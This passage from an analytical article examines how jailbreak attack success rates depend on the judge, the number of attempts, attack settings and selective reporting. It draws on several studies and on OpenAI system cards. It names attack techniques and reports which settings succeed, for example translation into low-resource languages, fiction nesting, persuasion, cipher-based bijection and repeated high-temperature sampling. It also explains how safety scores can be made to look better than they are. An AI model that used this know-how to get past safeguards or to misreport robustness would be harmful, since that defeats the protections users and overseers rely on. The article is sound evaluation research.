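The older judges remained in use after 2024. Huang and colleagues surveyed 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022, chosen because they were highly cited or had appeared at top conferences. Most used keyword detection or, less often, a general-purpose model as judge.

To see how judges fail, Huang and colleagues collected responses that looked like jailbreaks but weren't. Some were garbled, some drifted into general advice, and others only rephrased the request. Refusal-phrase matching counted 88% of the rephrasings as successes, while a rule that looks for agreeable words such as "Sure" counted 34%. When responses began by agreeing and then refused, refusal-phrase matching counted only 8% as successes and the agreeable-word rule counted 85%. Two judges both called "keyword matching" can therefore give quite different scores.

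HarmBench's classifier accepted 64% of the rephrasings, although it had near-zero bias in the human study. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues deliberately collected responses that could mislead a judge, and most test sets contain fewer such responses. The researchers used another model to find these responses and acknowledge that a few contained some harmful information.

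Keyword matching can also understate how often attacks succeed. A fully harmful answer may contain the word "illegal", which is on some lists of refusal words. In one study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, AdvBench's keyword matcher gave an ASR of 0% on every model for an attack based on persuasion, while another judge gave up to 43% on GPT models. A defense author who used the keyword matcher here could have reported complete protection against this attack and cited a widely used method.

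Huang and colleagues built a judge around a checklist for each request, with an average of 4.3 items that a useful answer would contain. The best of ten attacks scored about 30%, although attack authors had claimed more than 90% for some of the ten on other benchmarks. The drop cannot all be attributed to the judge, because the requests and the unit of measurement also changed. The 30% is the average share of checklist items that the responses contained, so an attack that delivers 30% of the items for every request would get the same score as one that delivers every item for 30% of the requests and none for the rest.

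### Eight attacks under three judges

The most direct recent test of judges is the October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with the same 50 AdvBench requests, which gives 150 cases per attack. They judged the results in three ways:

- Keyword matching looks for stock refusal phrases.
- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, gives each response a risk score, and anything above 0.5 is a success.
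- A rubric judge, the model Qwen3-30B, follows the StrongREJECT instructions and also uses a cutoff of 0.5.

The table gives each attack's ASR averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
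| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translating the requests into low-resource languages (those with little training text, such as Zulu) ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the rubric judge. Many of the responses only translated the request back into English. Persuasive prompts rank seventh under keyword matching and first under the rubric judge.

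No judge gives the lowest success rate for every attack. The classifier gives a lower rate than the rubric judge for six of the eight attacks, but a much higher rate for low-resource languages. For DeepInception, which places requests inside layers of fiction, the classifier counts no successes, while the rubric judge counts 56 in 150. A developer who tested only against DeepInception could therefore report an ASR of 0% or 37% for the same models, depending on the judge. Averaged over all eight attacks, the rate is 68.3% with keyword matching, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with the rubric judge.

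However, Llama 2 has the lowest average ASR under all three judges, followed by Qwen3 and then Vicuna. A developer choosing among these judges could have changed Llama 2's average from about 45% to 10%, but not its place in the ranking. In other cases, the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

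Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their three procedures differed when an attack produced several responses to a request. Keyword matching counted the attack as successful if any response lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier scored only one response, chosen by a separate scoring model. The rubric judge scored every response and kept the highest score. Part of the difference between the columns may therefore come from which response counted rather than from how each procedure scored it.

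They also didn't check the rubric judge against human labels in this setting. The judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided the PAIR attack, so it graded attacks it had helped produce. The first-place ranking of persuasive prompts, including a perfect 50 out of 50 on Vicuna, is therefore somewhat suspect, though PAIR got no obvious benefit from the same arrangement.

They ran each experiment once and don't claim statistical significance. With 50 requests per model, the standard error of a single rate is at most about 7 points. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too large to be sampling noise, but the difference between DeepInception's 37.3% and AutoDAN's 36.7% could easily be.

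In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times without any attack, at a common default temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, the model's ASR had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. Keyword matching gave 100% because every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, but some of those responses were incoherent text that repeated words from the request. An informal manual check put the rate at about 42%, closest to the rubric judge's result, but it relied on one author's subjective sense of what counts as a success.

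Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking without changing the judge. On Vicuna, DeepInception scored 32% and the rewriting attack 64% under the rubric judge. They then allowed DeepInception five responses per request instead of one, and cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Cutting the searches reduced both the starting points and the attempts available to rewriting, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

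### Six judges against human labels

Keyword matching is easy to criticize, and anyone reporting results today could choose among several better judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on two datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four older models. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals, so it contains more ambiguous cases. Five of the judges need a general-purpose model to grade responses, and Mu used the same model for all five so that any differences would come from the grading methods.

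JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, performed best. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, agreeing 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. HarmBench's classifier agreed 88.3% of the time on JailbreakQR and came third on JailMeter-Eva.

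Readers can't work out from a judge's accuracy how far off the ASR will be. Human annotators marked 73 of the 330 JailMeter-Eva responses (22.1%) as successes. Mu's scores for three of the judges are detailed enough to calculate how many successes each would have counted.

| Judge | Accuracy | Real successes found | False-positive rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | – | 22.1% |
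| JADES | 95.2% | 91.8% | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 93.0% | 89.0% | 5.8% | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 75.3% | 11.7% | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench's judge made 48 mistakes, three times as many as JADES, but its ASR is only 2.5 points higher. It counted 30 failures as successes and missed 18 successes, so its errors mostly cancel. The choice among validated judges may therefore affect ASR far less than the keyword-matching results suggest, though the errors may not cancel as much for a particular attack or model.

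The team that built JADES also created JailbreakQR, and the team that built JailMeter, another of the six judges, created JailMeter-Eva. Mu notes that a judge and a dataset from the same people may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as a jailbreak. JADES's lead on JailbreakQR is therefore weak evidence. Its lead on JailMeter-Eva is more convincing, especially since JailMeter finished behind JADES, StrongREJECT and HarmBench on its own team's data.

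Some of the disagreement with human labels also comes from different definitions of success. Mu counted partial successes as successes. JailbreakRadar's judge accepts incomplete or fictionalized help, whereas JailMeter's requires a reasonably complete answer. A developer could defend either standard, but the stricter one will normally give a lower ASR.

### From judge errors to a biased score

Once success has a definition, the effect of judge errors follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose there is one response per request, and call the true success rate $\alpha$. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Real successes make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the responses and contribute $TPR \times \alpha$ to the score. Failures make up the remaining $1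 - \alpha$ and contribute $FPR \times (1 - \alpha)$. Adding the two gives

$$E[ASR] = TPR \times \alpha + FPR \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Take a true rate of 10%. For a lenient judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected score is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.135$$

or 13.5%. For a strict judge with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.01, it is

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.069$$

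or 6.9%. The strict judge roughly halves the published rate, and a developer could easily justify using it. It is right about 95.1% of responses, against 94.5% for the lenient judge, because most responses are failures and it rarely gets those wrong. It also misses four of every ten real jailbreaks.

| True rate | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 6.9% |
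| 30% | 30.5% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 30.5% |

When the true rate is very low, false positives make up most of the score. With the lenient judge, even a model that nobody can jailbreak would get an ASR of about 5%. A developer with a well-protected model therefore has both a legitimate and a self-interested reason to want a judge with few false positives.

Which judge makes a defense look better depends on whether its authors report the drop in attack success rate in percentage points or the rate that remains. If a defense cuts the true rate from 50% to 10%, the measured drop is 34 points with the lenient judge and about 24 with the strict one. But the strict judge gives the lower final rate and the larger proportional reduction (77% against 72%).

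So far the judge's error rates have been the same for every system, but they can differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But its mistakes are mostly misses on one system and mostly false alarms on the other, so the expected scores are 46% and 60%. They also note a real case in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

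A defense can benefit from the same effect without stopping any jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues found that safety disclaimers and educational framing can lead model-based judges to mark harmful responses as harmless. For example, a defense might only make the model add such disclaimers. If the true rate stays at 30% and the judge's FPR stays at 0.05, but its TPR falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the measured ASR drops from 30.5% to 21.5%. The author can then report an apparent improvement of nine points.

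False positives matter much more when each request is attempted repeatedly and any success counts, because a single false positive marks the request as jailbroken. A judge that looks excellent on single responses may therefore be useless for scoring the best of 50. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would mark about 39.5% of requests as jailbroken after 50 failed attempts at each, if its mistakes were independent.

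Readers who know the error rates can undo the bias in the simple case by solving the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{ASR - FPR}{TPR - FPR}$$

For the lenient judge's 13.5%, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, or the original 10%. The correction works only if the error rates were measured on responses like the ones in the test, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues want authors to report them separately for each model and attack. If the published ASR were 3% and a reader applied the lenient judge's 5% false-positive rate, the "corrected" rate would be about −2%. That would mean either the 5% figure doesn't apply to these responses or the sample is too small for the correction.

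## How the choice of attack settings changes the score

Two testers can run the same named attack on the same model and get very different scores, because most attacks have settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, give the example of CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. It succeeded 24% of the time against Claude 2 with one programming language and 74% with another. The number of attempts per request can matter even more. A defender can get a low attack success rate by choosing a weak setting or allowing few attempts, and still truthfully say they tested against the attack.

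### How repeated attempts add up

With an independent 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts, $1 - 0.99^K$, is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. This calculation treats all requests as equally hard, which is unrealistic. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead give each request its own chance of success. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large *N*, the ASR after *N* attempts is then approximately

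$$ASR@N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how quickly the remaining failures disappear as attempts increase. When it is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, and repeating them achieves little.

The table compares three cases that all have an ASR of 9.1% after one attempt. The middle case uses $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, the values from a simulation by Feng and colleagues.

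| Attempts per request | Every request has a 9.1% chance | Chances follow a beta distribution | 9.1% of requests always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 99.1% | 65.7% | 9.1% |
| 392 | 100.0% | 84.6% | 9.1% |

Readers who see only the one-attempt score can't tell whether an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed on nearly every request or on fewer than a tenth of them.

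The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. When Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on HarmBench requests, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth. A defense author who wanted to include only the weaker attack would pick the random-change attack if the test allowed one attempt, and ADV-LLM if it allowed fifteen.

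*The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a rule that counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, so extra attempts lower the score. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five attempts give a score of 3% under this rule and 97% under a rule that requires only one success. The stricter rule is a reasonable measure of an attack's reliability, but it would be a poor measure of a safeguard, since an attacker usually needs only one good answer.

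"Fifty attempts" can also describe different tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, notes that near-duplicate prompts, independent variations and attacks that adapt to earlier responses produce different success curves. A defender could send 50 near-duplicates and report 50 attempts, though this tests little more than a single prompt would.

### A comparison of 392 responses with one

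The researchers who introduced the generation exploitation attack in 2023 reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined how the original researchers had calculated the two figures.

Generation exploitation changes how the model samples its responses, through settings such as temperature, without changing the request. The paper that introduced it used 49 sampling configurations and took eight responses from each, for 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the judge graded it. For GCG, the same paper used 500 optimization steps on each request and then graded a single response. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, and the scoring model reliably finds any success, taking 392 responses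 instead of one raises the chance of success from 1% to 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the comparison can't show whether GCG is the better attack. They say a fairer comparison would count any success among 392 of the 500 intermediate prompts GCG produces.

They also reran generation exploitation with 100 of its original requests, taking 49 responses to each request under every configuration. On the 13B chat model, the success rate for a single response stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but more went from almost no chance to a small one. The average therefore barely changed, but far more requests succeeded at least once. This partly contradicts the original claim that certain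 sampling configurations make a model more vulnerable. On the 7B model, however, the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature.

The original ranking could reverse under a single-response rule, since the 20% figure is below GCG's 31%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments and may not cover the same requests.

A single-response score can also vary slightly between runs, even when the tester turns off random sampling. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one configuration that should have produced the same response every time occasionally didn't, possibly because of how the software divided the model among several processors.

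### Asking again without an attack

Much of an elaborate attack's success may come from repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by taking the 160 requests from the comparison of 17 attacks and sending each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the original comparison, which also needed only one success in roughly 50 tries, the best attack scored 88% on this model and most others scored below 60%.

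The 83% probably overestimates real jailbreaks. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, and the temperature was 2.0, which makes responses unusually random. The judge was also the classifier that counted 80% of requests as successes in the repeated-request test by Nguyen and colleagues, where a rubric judge counted 50%. The comparison of 17 attacks used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable.

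Even 50% would be high for a method that only repeats the request. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want anyone proposing a new attack to show that it beats repeated sampling when any success counts. The same baseline would be useful in papers on defenses, because testing several sophisticated attacks with only one response each may leave out a stronger and much simpler test.

### Thirty-six settings of one attack

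Maple, Kumar and Tapwal studied the effect of varying an attack's own settings. They tested two families of attack on 100 HarmBench requests, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. In PAIR, a second model rewrites the request in response to the target's replies. They ran it with three prompt templates and one, two or three rounds of rewriting, for nine settings. Bijection learning teaches the target a made-up code and sends the request in that code. They varied how many letters the code changes and how many teaching examples the target gets, with six values of each, for 36 settings.

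They propose two measures to publish alongside the ASR. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is from the average:

$$VSM = \frac{\text{Best ASR} - \text{Mean ASR}}{\text{Best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if every setting works equally well, and close to 1 if one setting works and nearly all the others fail. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of settings tested, $S(v)$ is the set of requests that setting *v* breaks, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the full set of requests, then

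$$UC = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} S(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

| Attack and target | Worst setting | Mean | Best setting | Union Coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 17% | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 28% | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 0% | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
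| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

On Mistral-7B, the best of the 36 bijection attack settings succeeded on 81% of the requests, about five times the mean across settings. Fifteen settings succeeded on none. For every request, at least one setting succeeded.

The 81% probably isn't a good measure of bijection learning, though. By Maple and colleagues' definition, the six settings in its row of the grid leave every letter unchanged, so the request isn't in code at all. Those six settings average about 66%, while the other 30 average 6%, with a maximum of 28%. Maple and colleagues don't report how often Mistral-7B answers the plain requests without any attack, so we can't tell how much of the 81% is due to the attack. Their main point still holds, because the 30 settings that do use a code have a VSM of about 0.79.

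Union Coverage also mixes the effect of trying different settings with the effect of trying more often. Maple and colleagues ran PAIR as a single stream of attempts so that repeated sampling wouldn't affect each setting's score, but combining settings reintroduces that effect. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, the three templates broke 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests. If their successes were independent, together they would break about 93%, and they actually broke 88%. The combined score could therefore be this high even if no template were better than the others at particular requests. Running the best template three times might have worked about as well, and a future study could test this by giving both approaches the same number of attempts.

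### What the mean, the best setting and the union measure

The mean estimates what would happen if somebody picked a setting at random from the list, so it depends heavily on which settings are listed. If Maple and colleagues had added another 36 bijection settings that never work, the mean on Mistral-7B would have fallen from 15.9% to 8.0% and the VSM would have risen from 0.80 to 0.90, even though the model would be no safer. A defender who reports a mean can therefore lower it by adding weak settings to the list.

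The best single setting's score is relevant to an attacker who has to commit to one setting and already knows which works best. Testers normally find that setting by running all the settings on the same requests that produce the score, so luck makes it look slightly better than it is. Choosing the setting on one group of requests and scoring it on another avoids this, and Chouldechova and colleagues treat the two procedures as different measurements. Luck probably didn't matter much in the Mistral-7B results, because a neighboring setting scored 80%.

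The union describes an attacker who can try every setting on the list and recognize a useful answer. Adding settings can raise the union but never lower it. The union is usually the most informative of the three for a defender, because many real attackers can keep trying. It is still only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve, since they may try something that isn't on the list.

Some researchers would say that the best setting is the right one to publish, because it shows what an attacker can do. Maple and colleagues want to keep the best score, but they argue that different settings break different requests, so an attacker can do better than the best setting alone. That seems right, but it only supports publishing the union, meaning the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. The case for also publishing the mean is weaker, since attackers don't choose settings at random,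 though the mean does help readers judge whether a single published score is typical.

### How a defender could use the same results

Maple and colleagues worry mainly about attack papers that report only the most effective setting, but a defense author would be tempted to report only the least effective one. Suppose that a defense author adds a useless safeguard to Mistral-7B and tests it only with one of the 15 bijection settings that break nothing. The safeguard will look perfect because the reported ASR will be 0%.

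Readers would notice the problem if the author also reported the undefended model's ASR at that setting, because it would be 0% too. The defense looks good only if the author omits this baseline or uses a baseline from elsewhere, such as the 81% from the best setting. The problem is harder to spot when a developer reports on a finished model, because the report may not include an undefended baseline. On Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of the 36 settings scored 0%, so a developer who picked a setting at random would have a two-in-three chance of reporting complete resistance to bijection learning.

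An author can get a misleading result even with a proper baseline. For example, a defense might completely block the best attack setting on Mistral-7B and do nothing against the other 35.

| Measure | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| ASR at the one setting the defense blocks | 81% | 0% |
| Best of the 36 settings | 81% | 80% |
| Mean of the 36 settings | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| Union Coverage | 100% | at least 84% |

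An author who tested only the blocked setting could report that the defense cut the ASR from 81% to 0%. The author might have done this in good faith, by building the defense against the setting that earlier work had found to be the strongest. In practice, a defense against one setting would probably have some effect on similar ones, but readers can't know how much unless the author tests those too.

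### Thirty attacks under one protocol

The choice of attack can change the score as much as the choice of settings. Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry, a system that uses AI agents to turn papers about jailbreaks into working code, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They re-implemented 30 published attacks and ran each one under its own paper's conditions, then under a shared protocol.

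Under the papers' own conditions, the new scores were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual differences ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. When a new score was more than 10 points below the published one, an agent looked for faults in the code and made one more attempt to fix them, but scores that were too high got no such check. On the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this extra pass reduced the average gap from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which is enough to raise the average for all 30 attacks by nearly two points.

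Even so, the results suggest that most of these published scores were accurate for the settings their authors chose, though they don't show that those settings were typical. If an attack's author tried 20 settings and published the best result, that score would still pass this test, because Fang and colleagues copied the published setting.

Access to the original authors' code made a large difference. For five attacks, re-implementations averaged an ASR of 66.5% when based on the paper alone and 86.3% when they also drew on the code. The published average was 77.0%. For one attack, GTA, the code added 48.6 points. Fang and colleagues picked some of the five because their new scores exceeded the published ones by the most, so the average benefit across all attacks may be smaller. Still, a defense author who rebuilds an attack from its written description may end up with a much weaker version,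 which would make the defense look more effective than it is.

For the shared protocol, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on AdvBench requests against ten models, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5%, with individual attacks ranging from 0% to 94%. A developer who tested it only with DeepInception, TAP and AIM would have reported 0% for each, while one who used only AIR and two versions of JAIL-CON would have reported an average of 87%. DeepInception and TAP date from 2023, so an author could get two of those zeros just by relying on familiar attacks.

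GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looks safer, with an average attack success rate of 9.13%. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded against it, but Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and RTS 51.1%. A tester who picked three attacks at random would miss both of these about 81% of the time. A test with only a few attacks can therefore miss a serious weakness without any selective reporting, so readers can't easily infer bad faith from a low score.

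Different models are also weak against different kinds of attack. On GPT-5.1, attacks that generate many independent variations averaged 50.9%, while attacks that use the model's replies to improve the next prompt averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4, the first kind averaged 45.0% and the second 71.5%. Each average covers only five or six attacks, but they show that testing with only one kind of attack would favor some models over others.

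Even under the shared protocol, Fang and colleagues kept each attack's own parameters, including how many attempts it makes, so a high score may partly reflect more attempts. Comparing two models under the same attack is therefore more trustworthy than comparing two attacks.

### The objection that nobody can test every setting

The obvious practical objection to testing many settings is cost. The 36 bijection settings required 3,600 responses per model, and Maple and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because so many responses would have been too expensive. A third parameter with six values would have raised the total to 21,600 responses per model, and PAIR has several parameters that they held fixed, such as the choice of attacking model.

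Maple and colleagues reply that authors need only report the score for each setting they tried, along with the VSM and Union Coverage. Many authors already run several settings before choosing one to publish, so most of the extra work is in the reporting. Calculating the union also requires the result for each request at each setting, because a table of percentages doesn't show whether two settings succeeded on the same requests.

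The effect of the number of attempts is even easier to report fully. A tester who allows 50 attempts and records when each request first succeeds can calculate the any-success ASR for every number of attempts from 1 to 50. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the range of attempts before the test and publishing the ASR for every number in that range, so that testers can't stop at a favorable point.

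Testers can also estimate results for more attempts than they can afford. Feng and colleagues start from the ASR after *n* attempts and extend it to *N* with

$$ASR@N \approx 1 - (1 - ASR@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where they estimate $\alpha$ from how often each request succeeded in the first *n* attempts. If the ASR is 40% after 100 attempts, the formula predicts 76% after 1,000 when $\alpha$ is 0.4, but only 52% when it is 0.1. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. The estimate applies only to the particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so it can't replace testing other attacks.

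These replies answer the objection about cost, but a defense author still chooses which settings to try and which to list. The author can try only weak settings and list them all, or leave out the ones where the defense did badly. An expert can spot the first problem by seeing which strong settings are missing from the list, and another team can then run them. The list does little about the second problem, because readers still can't see which settings the author ran and left out.

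## What developers and defense authors report, and what they leave out

Outsiders can't see the results that a developer or defense author leaves out, so they have to look for indirect signs of selection. A test may disappear from the next system card, an older model's score may change, or an outside tester may get a different result. Each of these can also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI is a useful case because it has changed its jailbreak tests several times and has usually given a reason.

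### How OpenAI's jailbreak tests changed

OpenAI's older jailbreak test was based on StrongREJECT. The version OpenAI (2025) described in August had 60 questions, each in about 20 variations, such as translations or added distracting instructions. Its score, Goodness@0.1, is the average harmlessness of the worst 10% of responses. If 60 of 1,200 responses were fully harmful and the rest harmless, the average over all responses would be 95%, but Goodness@0.1 would be 50%.

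OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, says that the company replaced this test before launching GPT-5.4. In the new test, an attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI called the new test more challenging and based the attackers on exercises in which testers had tried to break its models. It used the same kind of attacker in its May card for GPT-5.5 Instant and its July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In September, OpenAI kept a multiturn test for GPT-6 Astra and added a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity.

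| | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Multiturn | Multiturn | Multiturn, plus a fixed set of prompts |
| What lowers the multiturn score | Responses that break OpenAI's policies | Responses that meaningfully help someone do harm | Responses that meaningfully help someone do harm |
| Multiturn score | Worst case over repeated attacks | Worst case, by number of attempts | Worst case, by number of attempts |
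| Production filters | Not stated in the jailbreak section | Not all active | Off |
| OpenAI's reading of the result | Chart only | Similar to GPT-5.5 | Better than earlier models |

Some of these choices make OpenAI's results look worse, such as testing Astra without filters and counting one unsafe answer among several attempts as a failure. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs capability tests at the highest reasoning setting and safety tests at the lowest one users get, because most usage happens there. A fixed rule like this makes it harder to choose a setting after seeing the scores.

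The change in what lowers the score is harder to assess. A response can break a policy without helping an attacker, so the July criterion is probably more lenient than the April one. It may also be better, since a useless answer is hardly a successful jailbreak. But the jailbreak section of the July card doesn't discuss the change, and OpenAI plots the multiturn results in charts without a table of values, which makes it hard to compare a model's scores between cards.

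None of the three jailbreak sections includes the grading model's name or error rate. OpenAI does acknowledge that the grader has to be right every time across many attempts, and therefore expects more variance. False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts and make the model look weaker, so OpenAI has more reason to look for them than for harmful responses the grader missed.

The April card gives a score only for the new jailbreak test, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 got better or worse on the old one. OpenAI handled a similar change better in its GPT-5 card, which reported results on both a harder set of production conversations and the older standard set.

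OpenAI moved to a harder test and then published unflattering results on it, so it would be hard to call the switch selective reporting. In July, it said that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 and referred to "regressions" against previous models, but described the results as "directional rather than definitive" and said that it was still changing the test. In September, it called Astra's improvement under multiturn attack "promising evidence" that its robustness carries over to new attacks. The test may have improved by then, as OpenAI had said it would, but the company attached the stronger caveat to the disappointing result, and we don't know whether it would have done so if GPT-5.6 had scored well.

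### A test set that favors newer models

OpenAI discloses that the fixed prompt set in the September card is biased. Attacker models wrote the prompts under instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less often than Astra.

The effect can be large. Suppose two models are equally robust: 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed against each, and 30 succeed against both. If a tester keeps only the 100 attacks that beat the older model, the older model will refuse 0% of them and the newer model will refuse 70%. If the tester instead keeps the 100 that beat the newer model, the scores will be reversed.

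OpenAI reported that, on its set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. This case is less extreme, because Sol's refusal rate shows that the set can't consist only of attacks that reliably beat it. But if OpenAI built the set in the same way, its choice of prompts accounts for part of the 32.5-point difference.

Half of the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is a sensible check on whether Astra has merely learned to recognize one attacker's style. The newer model still has an advantage, because that attacker apparently also targeted older models. The multiturn test is less affected by this problem because its attackers respond to whichever model they face. Astra improved on that test too, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

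A developer could use this kind of test to show an improvement with every release, just by collecting the attacks that beat the last model. OpenAI's warning lets readers allow for the bias, but someone who sees only 91.5% and 59% in a news story won't know to allow for it.

### When the previous model's score changes

OpenAI's cards compare each new model with older ones, and OpenAI warns that the older scores may differ slightly from those published at launch because it uses more recent versions of the models. The clearest example of these differences is in its tests of disallowed content. These tests use difficult conversations based on real usage and aren't jailbreak tests, but OpenAI publishes the scores in tables, so readers can check them. The table gives the share of responses that the grader did not mark as unsafe.

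| Category | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Self-harm | 95.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Violence (renamed "gore" in July) | 84.6% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Sexual content | 92.5% | 94.4% | 94.8% |

On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol is 2.8 points better than GPT-5.5's July score and 1.4 points worse than its April score. On violent illicit behavior, GPT-5.6 Sol is 0.6 points worse than the July score and 4.5 points worse than the April score. Both cards also list GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and those models' scores in these four categories did not change.

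OpenAI's explanation about newer versions could account for this, since GPT-5.5 was the newest of the older models and so perhaps the most likely to have changed. Random variation could explain some of it too. Every score in the violence or gore row is a multiple of 1/65, so that test probably has 65 conversations. At that size, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points. OpenAI also singled out gore as the category in which GPT-5.6 did worse, which is not what we would expect from a company trying to hide bad results.

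The July card also merges the "harassment" and "hate" categories, which OpenAI says it did to remove overlap. In April, harassment had the lowest score in the table for all four models, between 70.6% and 82.2%. The merged row gives GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the same scores they had in April for hate alone (80.8%, 92.7% and 94.3%). OpenAI may simply have reused old results, but the comparison no longer includes the lowest April scores.

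GPT-5.5's hate score also rose from 86.8% in April to 100% in the merged July row. OpenAI had investigated the lower score in April and found that it came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It left the score in the table and explained the problem in a note. That is good practice, although low scores are the most likely to prompt an investigation.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection figures

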